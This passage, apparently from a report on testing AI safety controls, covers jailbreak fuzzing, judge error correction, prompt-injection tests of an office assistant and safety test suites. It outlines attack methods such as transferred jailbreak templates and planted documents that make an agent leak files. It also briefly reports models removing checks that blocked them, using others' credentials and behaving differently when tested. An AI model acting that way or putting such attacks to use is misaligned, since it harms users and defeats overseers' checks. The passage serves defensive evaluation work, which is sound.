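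Attackers who don't have the target's weights can still use a method that requires weights by running it on another model and reusing the results on the target. Xu and colleagues developed templates on two open models, then tried them unchanged on six models that they could reach only over the internet. The best template worked on 44% of requests on average, ranging from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini-2.5-Pro.

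### When the fuzzer exploits the judge

A fuzzer searches for inputs that earn a reward, and it gets the same reward whether a jailbreak is real or the judge has mistaken a harmless reply for one. Even a good judge can therefore mislead a long search. Yu and colleagues trained a judge on replies they had labelled by hand. On held-out replies, it agreed with their labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 71% for a rule that matched stock refusal phrases. It mistook 2.7% of harmless replies for jailbreaks.

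That small error rate matters because the fuzzer could send up to 500 messages per question and stopped at the first apparent success. If the model refused every message and the judge's errors were independent, the first false success would come after about 37 messages on average. The fuzzer would then report a jailbreak for a question the model had never answered. A fuzzer that continued would compound the error by adding the misjudged template to the pool and producing more like it.

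The usual remedy for this overfitting is to confirm the results with a judge that was not used in the search. NeuronFuzz uses the alarm score to guide its search, then has two separate models judge the final reply, with people settling any disagreement. Ghate and colleagues had two other language models re-judge all their conversations, and these agreed with the original judge 86% and 79% of the time. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share blind spots. Defining a failure and handling false alarms are part of designing the judge, not the search.

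### No agreed measure of coverage

A software tester can report that a fuzzer ran 80% of a program's branches, but testers of language models have no comparable measure of how much remains untested.

One candidate is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold at least once across all the test messages. It comes from work on image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several versions of it on language models, including GPT-2, BERT and Llama.

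Neuron coverage measures usually rose when the test messages became more varied, in 26 of 33 set-ups by one definition of variety and 30 of 33 by another. But inputs that caused the model to make mistakes added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so coverage seems to have risen mainly because the inputs were new. Using coverage to guide the search produced only slightly more successful adversarial inputs, with a gain of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test would have found the model's weaknesses.

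RoleFUZZER measures coverage of user behaviour instead. Ghate and colleagues gave models a role with four rules, such as a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions. They combined each rule with four user goals and four ways of pursuing them, which makes a grid of 64 cells. One cell might hold a student who tries to get an essay written by being friendly. Language models played the users, and the fuzzer steered them towards cells it hadn't yet tried.

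Across five roles and three models, RoleFUZZER covered at least 89% of the grid in 240 conversations. When the researchers removed the grid and asked a language model to invent difficult users, coverage fell to between 39% and 69%. This comparison is a little unfair, since only RoleFUZZER was designed to fill the grid. More convincingly, the same number of conversations produced 26% more types of failure with the grid, as judged by a separate method of grouping failures.

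One role was a web agent working under company policies, much like the office assistant. It failed mostly in conversations where an employee built rapport and then tried to steer its actions. Nobody in these tests played a determined attacker, so the results concern ordinary pressure from users.

A grid like this lets readers see what the testers tried and object if something is missing. But RoleFUZZER counts a cell as covered after a single matching message, even though every cell contains countless possible conversations. The percentage also depends on how the testers drew the grid, because a coarser one would be easier to fill but would show less about what they tried.

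### Fuzzing a learned filter

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Open, Closed and Broken*, a fuzzing study of a filter and three chat models. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems and advertises it in the same article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in guardrails are weak. The team generated 100 variants of each of four forbidden requests about weapons and sent them all to the four systems. The article doesn't name the systems, which dated from 2024 and 2025.

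The filter let through 97 to 99 of every 100 variants, and the chat models complied with 1 to 90. One commercial model complied with 5 to 16 variants of each of three requests but 90 of the fourth, although all four sought similar information. A tester who tried only one of the first three would have thought the model much safer than it was.

The filter's result isn't directly comparable with the chat models' results. A chat model failed only if its reply contained the forbidden information, whereas the filter failed whenever it labelled a variant harmless. The team made the variants by random editing, which may have garbled some so badly that they were no longer real requests, and letting those through does no harm. Unit 42 also doesn't report how often the filter caught the original requests, so we can't tell how many of its failures fuzzing caused. The team acknowledges that it didn't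 test complete applications with several layers of control.

Even so, a score of 97 or more out of 100 on every request is hard to explain by garbling alone, because the same variants drew forbidden information from some of the chat models. The filter's developers could add the variants to its training data, but they would have to fuzz the retrained filter to find the next gap, because a learned filter has no line of code that specifies which messages to block.

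### Fuzzing a permission check

The office assistant's permission check is ordinary code, so testers can fuzz it much more thoroughly. Instead of running the language model, they can connect the check to a fake mail server and have a program make every request the assistant could make. If the check blocks every unauthorized request in that test, it will also block any that an injected document persuades the real assistant to make.

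This is property-based fuzzing. The tester writes down a property, a rule that must hold after every possible sequence of events, and the fuzzer looks for a sequence that breaks it. For the office assistant, the property could be:

```
for every version of a file and every outside recipient:
    if that version reached that recipient,
    the user had already approved that version for that recipient
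```

The fuzzer then generates random sequences of events. The user may approve a file for a recipient or withdraw the approval, and someone may edit or rename the file. The assistant may attach the file to an email, share a link to the folder that contains it, write to a group address that includes an outsider, or submit a confirmation on the user's behalf. After each sequence, the fuzzer compares what the mail server sent with what the user approved. This comparison requires no judgement about language, and the same sequence gives the same result every time.

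Suppose the fuzzer finds a sequence of 40 events that leaks a confidential file to a supplier. Most of those events are irrelevant, so the fuzzer removes them one by one, checking each time that the leak still occurs. Three remain: the user approves a price list for the supplier, a colleague replaces the file's contents with an internal draft, and the assistant sends it. The engineer can then see that the approval check compares file names and ignores contents. They can fix it by tying each approval to a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents do.

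Coverage is also well defined here, because the engineer can see which branches of the check the tests never reached. Sometimes the engineer can even test every case. With three files and three outside recipients, there are 9 possible approvals, 9 possible emails and 3 possible replacements, or 21 events in all. That makes 204,204 sequences of up to four events, few enough for a computer to run them all. If none breaks the property, the engineer has proved that it holds for all cases of that size, which fuzzing could not prove for the learned filter.

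The proof covers only what the property describes. If the assistant can also upload files to a website, and the check doesn't inspect uploads, the fuzzer will find nothing wrong. The property also counts every click on "approve" as a real decision. A document containing injected instructions might lead the assistant to describe a confidential draft as the lunch menu, and a busy user might approve it without looking. The file would then leave the company even though the check worked as designed.

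## How a test harness decides that a control has failed

A test harness can check a mail server's log to see whether a file left the company, but most tests of a language model end in a reply that a judge has to interpret. The judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless reply. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags.

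### Word matching

The judge that takes the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry". If a reply contains none of them, the judge counts the attack as a success. According to *JailbreakEval* (2024), this was the second most common judge in jailbreak research, with 23.1% usage, and each study used its own list.

Word matching counts a refusal as a jailbreak if the refusal contains none of the phrases on its list. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a model that was asked to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about poisoning instead, but it used no listed phrase, so word matching counted a jailbreak. Gibberish also counts as a jailbreak because it contains no listed phrase. The method also misses jailbreaks in which the model apologises and then answers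 anyway.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge and a GPT-4 judge with three experts on 100 replies. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless replies, while the GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the real jailbreaks. In an earlier test on 300 examples, *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that word matching agreed with human labels only 56.0% of the time.

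### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to judge replies from labelled examples, so its verdicts depend on what the labels record. Some researchers reuse classifiers that detect toxic language, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an abusive reply may not answer the request and a dangerous answer may be polite. Labels that record whether the reply does what the attacker asked work better. The HarmBench classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 2 further trained for this task, agreed with human labels on 88.3% of the 400 replies in one of Mu's two datasets.

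Classifiers can still produce too many false alarms. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, found that Meta's Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge produced fewer false alarms but agreed with people less often overall, so it must have missed more real failures.

### Language models as judges

A tester can also use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a reply complies with the request. This judge can follow an argument or recognise an unusual refusal, but it can mistake a reply that merely sounds compliant for one that complies. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The reply begins "Certainly" and then explains how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge counts it as a jailbreak.

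The verdict also depends heavily on which model is the judge. Davis and colleagues ran one attack with three small models as yes/no judges, and the attack's reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. The judge also took part in the attack, so the replies may have differed between runs. A rubric narrowed the range to 22–50%.

Rubrics break the decision into parts. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier judges greatly overstated how often jailbreaks worked because they counted replies with little useful content as successes. Their judge first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. A later method, JADES, divides the forbidden request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

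Mu compared six judges, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. JADES did best on both datasets, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%, and StrongREJECT came second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the dataset without refusals, more than a third of the replies it flagged were not real jailbreaks. The JADES team also created one of the datasets, but JADES did best on the other too, so that connection can't fully explain its lead.

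Judges with stricter criteria for a jailbreak tend to miss more real ones. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini apply their thresholds for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Against 600 human labels, this judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. Davis and colleagues had a model guess the original request from the reply alone, then compared the guess with similar decoys. Their method almost never flagged a refusal, but around 40% of genuine answers revealed too little for the model to reconstruct the request.

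### Human reviewers

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, though people disagree as well. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies. Their reliability score, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.88 for whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it made the harm seem legitimate and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm. One person then labelled the rest of the 859 replies, so nobody can measure disagreement on those.

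Reviewers also need to know the subject. A layperson may miss a dangerous detail that a chemist might recognise in a vague-looking reply, or may accept a confident recipe that wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues' reviewers were red-teamers, not subject experts. They asked only whether a technical answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess.

### Checks of the system's state

Testers can judge an agent by what it did rather than what it said. For the office assistant, a program can search the mail server's log for a file that reached an outsider without approval. If the assistant says "I've sent the file" but no email left, this check doesn't record a failure.

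The check can still flag harmless emails and miss real failures. The company's definition of a leak includes any twenty consecutive words from a file, so if every document and every email ends with the same legal notice, the check will flag every email to an outsider. Testers can avoid this by planting a unique marker in each test file and searching for that instead. But the marker won't reveal a leak if the assistant paraphrases the file or uploads it somewhere the check doesn't look. If the assistant obeys an injected instruction but mistypes the address, no file leaks and the log looks clean, even though the model's training has failed.

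Some harnesses have a language model read the evidence of what an agent did. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, used such a judge and had people review 100 runs without seeing its verdicts. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 runs, and the other four were false alarms by the judge.

### Testing developers' published claims

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) showed how far an automated count can differ from a human one. Its method, LEST, starts from what developers claim about their own models. The researchers took 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which the developers report each model's risks and test results. Outsiders could test only 29 of the claims by sending prompts, and a change from refusing a request to answering it would count against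 only 11 of those.

The rest of the test had four steps:

1. The researchers chose 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and recorded which claims each one tested. The requests covered 9 of the 11 claims.
2. A fuzzer varied the requests with seven kinds of edit, such as paraphrasing, swapping in synonyms or naming a different social group. It did not use the models' replies to guide the search. After filtering, 1,836 variants remained.
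3. Both models received the originals and the variants, and three classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. A case became a candidate failure if a model refused the original but complied with a variant.
4. Three people checked every candidate. They asked whether the variant was still a harmful request and whether the model had really complied.

The classifiers flagged 312 candidates, but only 19 survived review. In 159 cases the edit had removed the harmful intent, so a helpful reply was not a failure. The reviewers then read the replies in the 135 cases where the intent was intact or unclear, and found that 94 did not comply. Many of the false alarms therefore came from the input generator, not the judge.

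Edits that removed a request's harmful intent were also concentrated among the apparent failures. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89.3% kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28.2% of the 312 apparent failures. A model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so such requests are overrepresented among those it answers. Checking a random sample of inputs would not have revealed how many of the apparent failures had lost their harmful intent.

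The 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims, though one of the six depends on a broad reading of the claim. Claude Opus 4.8's system card says that the model's habit of abstaining on a bias benchmark "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues count a reply listing ethnic slurs as a counterexample. The model gave such a list in all five runs, which is a real failure, but the claim was about its answers to the benchmark's questions. The study may also have missed failures, because the reviewers' agreement was only moderate and nobody checked the replies that the classifiers had passed.

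### Correcting for the judge's errors

False alarms can outnumber real failures even when the judge is fairly good, because most replies are harmless. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests and the control fails in 1% of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 harmless replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
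|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The harness reports a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged cases are real. In general:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the error in the observed failure rate changes direction as the true rate rises. With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above one third, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms.

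Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

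Timm and colleagues' strict judge makes their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak harder to reach. By the same formula, at the judge's overall error rates, a method has to work on about 98% of questions to register a 75% success rate. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, even a method that worked on every question would register only about 67%. The judge probably does better on the fuller answers that strong attacks produce, since Timm and colleagues recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Still, their counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

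Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled replies, and when failures are rare, small mistakes in those estimates can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the testers in the example estimate the false-positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate more than doubles, to 2.2%. If they estimate it at 6%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled harmless replies.

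People could find the 90 real failures by reading the 585 flagged replies. The ten missed failures are harder to find because they are among 9,415 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them.

The correction is even less reliable when the judge is poor. The formula divides by the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when this gap is small. If the judge flags nothing, the control may never have failed, or the judge may be unable to recognise failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

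### Why a search finds the judge's errors

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test replies as on the replies people labelled. A fuzzer undermines this assumption because it generates new prompts from those the judge has rewarded. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless replies, but 60% of harmless replies in which the model invents an official-looking document. Prompts that produce such documents will be rewarded more often, so the fuzzer will generate more of them. The false-positive rate will then climb towards 60%, even though the judge is unchanged.

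*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an automated judge's verdicts on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

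Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with people 88.3% of the time in Mu's test. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose only replies that a judge had already flagged, which left few easy refusals. The result is weak evidence of how well judges handle ordinary replies, but it is relevant to a search, because the replies left at the end have been through the same kind of selection.

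The usual remedy is to have a separate judge give the final verdict, and JailbreakBench enforces this by barring entrants from using its judge when they develop an attack or defence. A separate judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges got a reply wrong, the remaining judge was also much less accurate than usual. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

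People should then check a sample of the search's output, because error rates from an older set of replies may no longer apply. The sample should include unflagged replies so that reviewers can find failures the judge missed. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them.

For agents, a state check is harder for a search to fool because a convincing reply alone can't add an email to the server's log. The office assistant's testers could let the fuzzer use a language model's scores to decide what to try next, but count a leak only when a file's marker reaches an outside address without approval. Dangerous advice from a chatbot leaves no such record to check, so its testers still need people to read the replies.

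## Fixed test suites and regression tests

A fuzzer sends different inputs on every run. If it finds fewer failures than last month, the control may have improved, or the fuzzer may have missed some by chance. Testers therefore store the important cases and rerun them whenever the system changes. The main purpose of a stored test suite is to catch regressions, which are failures that appear after a change or return after a repair.

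### Building a suite

Test cases come from incidents, published research and the developer's own searches. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often turns a failure it has identified into a fixed set of tasks and runs them on each new generation of models. It also uses auditor agents, AI systems that look for misbehaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings and adapting to what it does. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. When a finding like this exposes a gap in the suite, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a fixed test from it.

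A stored case needs more than a prompt. For the office assistant, it would include a copy of the mailbox and shared drive, an ordinary task, the planted document, and the program that checks for a leaked marker. If the mailbox differs between runs, testers can't tell whether a new result comes from the control or from the mailbox.

Each attack should also have a harmless counterpart. If an attack plants text to get a price list sent to a supplier, the user in the counterpart could ask for the same list to be sent to the same supplier, and approve it. A control that blocks both is stopping the assistant from doing legitimate work with suppliers. Some requests are ambiguous, and Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm have a separate group for these, such as messages that might be fiction or research. Counting refusals can't grade the responses to ambiguous requests, so the suite has to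 describe what a good answer would be. In its criteria for evaluations, Anthropic recommends a rubric that separates severe cases from mild ones, with a pass or fail for each aspect of the behaviour.

Because a model's replies vary, testers should run each case many times and keep the result of every run. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with their underlying models, using three runs of 50 requests in its single-message tests. The researchers knew how many requests each system had refused in each run, but not which requests it had refused more than once. If a system refuses 40 of 50 requests in every run, the totals don't show whether it always answers the same ten or might occasionally answer any of the 50.

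The developer also sets a pass threshold and holds back any version that misses it. For a permission check, which is ordinary code, a single leak should be enough to block a release. For a model, the threshold is usually a rate, and a single overall rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose a suite runs 200 attacks ten times each and tolerates failures in up to 1% of runs. Two attacks could then succeed every single time, and the version would still pass. A separate limit for each case would catch them. (The next section covers how many runs it takes to support a given rate.)

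### What one test case contains

Public suites let outsiders compare models from different developers. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that several of the fuzzing studies drew on, is one of the best known. Scale AI's *Fortress* introduces a suite that covers risks to national security and public safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, presents the first draft of its jailbreak benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests how well agents resist prompt injection.

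| Suite | One test case | What counts against the system |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A harmful request, sometimes set in a longer scenario, or a request for copyrighted text | It complies |
| FORTRESS | An adversarial prompt written by an expert, a harmless prompt on a similar topic, and four to seven yes/no questions about the reply to the adversarial one | The reply earns "yes" answers, or the system refuses the harmless prompt |
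| MLCommons | A hazardous prompt, either plain or disguised by a standard attack such as role-play | Its safety score falls under attack |
| AgentDojo | A simulated workplace or bank, a user's task, and text planted in the data that a tool returns | A program finds that the agent carried out the attacker's goal |

FORTRESS shows why the harmless prompts matter. Three language models answer the yes/no questions about each reply, and the reply's risk score is the percentage of questions that at least two of them answer yes. In results last updated in September 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 13% but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, had a risk score of 18% and refused only 5%. DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74% and refused almost no harmless prompts. Anyone who compared only the risk scores of these now-old models would have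 chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose refusals of harmless prompts would have frustrated many users.

The MLCommons benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's normal safety score and its score under attack. Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the models got a lower grade. The gap alone is a poor way to choose between models. A model that drops from 95% to 80% has a much larger gap than one that drops from 60% to 58%, yet it is far safer under attack. MLCommons uses the same judge for both scores so that the gap reflects only the attacks. This works if the judge makes errors equally often with and without attacks, but the research on judges gives some reason to doubt that.

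AgentDojo is the closest of the four to the office assistant. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and its programs inspect the state of the simulated environment to determine whether each attack succeeded. It also checks whether the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Some defences that did well on its stored attacks later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

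### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Testers can use existing software to run these tests. NVIDIA's garak, for example, is a command-line scanner. A generator connects it to the target, probes send known kinds of attack, and detectors examine the replies. Garak then reports how often the target failed each probe, which makes it useful for a first look at an unfamiliar model.

Microsoft's PyRIT is a set of components that the tester combines by writing Python code. Targets connect to the systems under test, converters transform prompts (by translating or encoding them, for example), scorers evaluate replies, and memory stores the exchanges. The tester can also build attacks that run over several messages. This takes more work than running a scan but suits a system with unusual tools or permissions.

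A tester using promptfoo starts by describing the application. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* explains that promptfoo's plugins produce prompts aimed at particular vulnerabilities, and its strategies determine how to deliver them, for example in one message or over a conversation. A grader model then judges the replies. Because a language model writes many of the prompts, a tester who wants a regression suite has to save them and rerun the same set.

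NVISO, a security company, used promptfoo to test a deliberately weak chatbot that had three tools. Ordinary users were supposed to have access to only one, but the chatbot only told the model what each user was allowed to do, and no code enforced it. The grader passed 93.33% of the test cases. A manual review found a failure the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. When NVISO added a strategy that keeps revising its prompts, the pass rate fell to 73.3%. These percentages are consistent with a run of just 15 cases, so a couple of replies could account for the difference between the strategies. The missing permission check is a more solid finding, and NVISO could have found it by reading the code.

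### Following one finding through repair

Suppose a fuzzer finds that a supplier's document can make the office assistant copy two paragraphs of a confidential contract into an email. The permission check holds attachments for approval but doesn't inspect the message text. Two paragraphs are well over the twenty words the company counts as a leak.

The testers begin by reproducing the failure. They restore the same assistant version, mailbox and files, then run the task 50 times. The text leaks in 12 runs, or 24%.

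The testers then trim the test case to the part that causes the leak. The supplier's document is three pages long, and most of it is probably irrelevant. When they trim a failing sequence for the permission check, they need only one rerun to see whether it still fails. With a language model, they need many reruns after each cut, because a drop from 12 leaks to 9 could easily be chance. Eventually they are left with one sentence, written to look like a note from the finance department.

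The short version makes it easier to see what to vary. The testers change the supposed sender, the language, the information requested and the place where the text is hidden to make 60 variants. They show 40 to the engineers and hold back 20, including every variant hidden in a calendar invitation. If the testers had picked the 20 at random, most would have been nearly identical to one of the 40, and passing them would have proved little.

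The engineers consider three fixes. The table gives invented results, with leaks as a share of runs.

| Fix | Reported case | 40 variants the engineers saw | 20 held-out variants | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 21% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Filter out the reported wording | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Retrain the model on the 40 variants | 0% | 1% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Block messages that quote twenty words or more from an internal file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

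If the suite contained only the reported case, all three fixes would pass. The engineers built the filter to match one sentence, and the suite would test it with that same sentence. An attacker only has to rephrase the sentence to get past the filter, just as a variation on a blocked template still worked on ChatGPT in the GPTFuzzer study.

Retraining does better, though the difference between 1% and 12% shows that the model learned more about the 40 examples than about the weakness they share. The last fix compares outgoing text with the company's files, so it stops every leak in the test however the request is worded, but a paraphrase of the contract would still get through. It also wrongly blocks more than 1 task in 100, the company's limit, because staff often have good reason to quote a contract. The company could hold these messages for approval instead, as it already does with files.

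The testers rerun the entire suite after any fix, because a change that removes one vulnerability can reintroduce another. They keep the short case, its variants and the harmless counterparts for future releases. Each time the engineers adjust a fix after learning which held-out variants failed, those variants no longer show whether the fix works on unseen cases, so the testers have to write new ones.

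### How suites lose their value

A test suite can become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several suites. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, with almost every model passing almost every case. A saturated dataset can't show which of two good models is safer. It can still catch a regression, because a new version that starts failing cases other models pass has clearly got worse.

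HarmBench still separated the 81 models, with a pass rate of 67% under a strict standard that required full marks from two judges. But its score mixes different abilities. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their prediction error was 0.258 when they estimated three separate abilities for each model (for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and copyrighted text), compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability version.

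About a quarter of HarmBench's cases concern copyright, and this mix can greatly affect a model's overall pass rate. A model that reproduces every copyrighted text but refuses all the other requests would pass about 75% of the cases. A model that never breaches copyright but answers a third of the other requests, including those about weapons, would also pass about 75%. A developer worried about weapons should look at the results for those cases separately.

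Publishing a suite also helps developers pass it. Its cases can end up in a model's training data, by accident or deliberately, and the model may then refuse a request because its wording matches the training data. Testers can check for this by rewording the cases. If a model refuses the originals much more often than equally harmful rewordings, its score on the originals overstates how well it refuses harmful requests.

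Another defence is to keep some cases private. Scale AI has a private set of prompts for FORTRESS as well as the 500 public ones, and says its leaderboard uses both. However, it labels the scores in its chart as based on the public dataset only. If the label is right, the private set doesn't protect those scores. Outsiders also can't check whether private cases are any good.

Training can make a test suite less informative even if the model is never trained on its cases. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem after reading the system card for Claude 4, which describes Anthropic running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. If a developer trains a model until it passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model will pass most of them whether training removed the underlying problem or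 only its symptoms in those tests. The card doesn't explicitly describe this stopping rule; nostalgebraist infers it. The obvious remedy is to keep a separate suite that nobody consults until training is over.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite, since a model might behave better during a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one would fail.

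All of this makes it hard to generalise from a suite's results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, as saying that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested.

### Anthropic on refusal rates and single prompts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) discusses two common shortcuts in suite design: measuring safety by how often a model refuses, and sending each request as a single message with no surrounding conversation. Anthropic bases its recommendations on its own experience of building evaluations.

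Anthropic's main example on refusals is a model that declines to discuss anything related to suicide. The model would get an excellent refusal score but abandon people who need help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that "when a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together, as FORTRESS does. A yes/no refusal check can't identify the partial answers that Anthropic often considers best, so a suite that follows this advice needs detailed rubrics and judges able to apply them.

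Single-prompt tests miss harm that builds over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who wants help with a romance scam but presents it as finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

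Counting a conversation as failed if any reply is bad makes sense, because an attacker needs only one useful answer, but it makes the failure rate depend on the length of the conversation. If a model gives a bad reply 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 18% of conversations with ten replies (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A developer that switches from single prompts to conversations could report a much higher failure rate for a model that hasn't changed. Developers need to publish the length of the conversations along with the score.

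Testers need to say which controls were on. Ryan reports that Anthropic runs some evaluations with the standard safeguards disabled, to measure the model's baseline behaviour. A bad score in such a test doesn't show that an attacker could get the same answers from the finished product, where a filter might block them.

Anthropic also distinguishes between observing how a model behaves and testing whether a particular change affected its behavior. A suite can isolate the effect of a change only if little else differs. To test a fix to the office assistant, for example, the testers should run the same version with and without it. If they compare this month's release with last month's, any improvement could come from some other update.

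Simulated conversations make it harder to compare models, because the simulated user may say something different each time. A stored script avoids this, but its later messages may not make sense as replies to what a new model says. For ordinary chats, OpenAI partly solves this by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. Every model then gets the same history, but the test doesn't show whether a model would have let the conversation get that far.

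## What a test run with no failures establishes

Suppose testers give the office assistant 520 tasks, each with a planted document, and no file leaves the company without approval. This is the best possible result, but it doesn't establish the company's claim that files leak in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks. An assistant that leaked in 1 task out of 300 would still pass all 520 tests about one time in six.

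### An upper bound from zero failures

If each task has probability p of leaking a file, then n independent tasks all finish without a leak with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 520 tasks in a row without a leak would happen only 0.5% of the time, so the testers can fairly safely rule out a rate that high. If p were 0.1%, it would happen 59% of the time.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5% chance of happening:

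(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 tasks, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The company's claim is nearly six times stricter. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the testers would need 2,995 tasks without a leak.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

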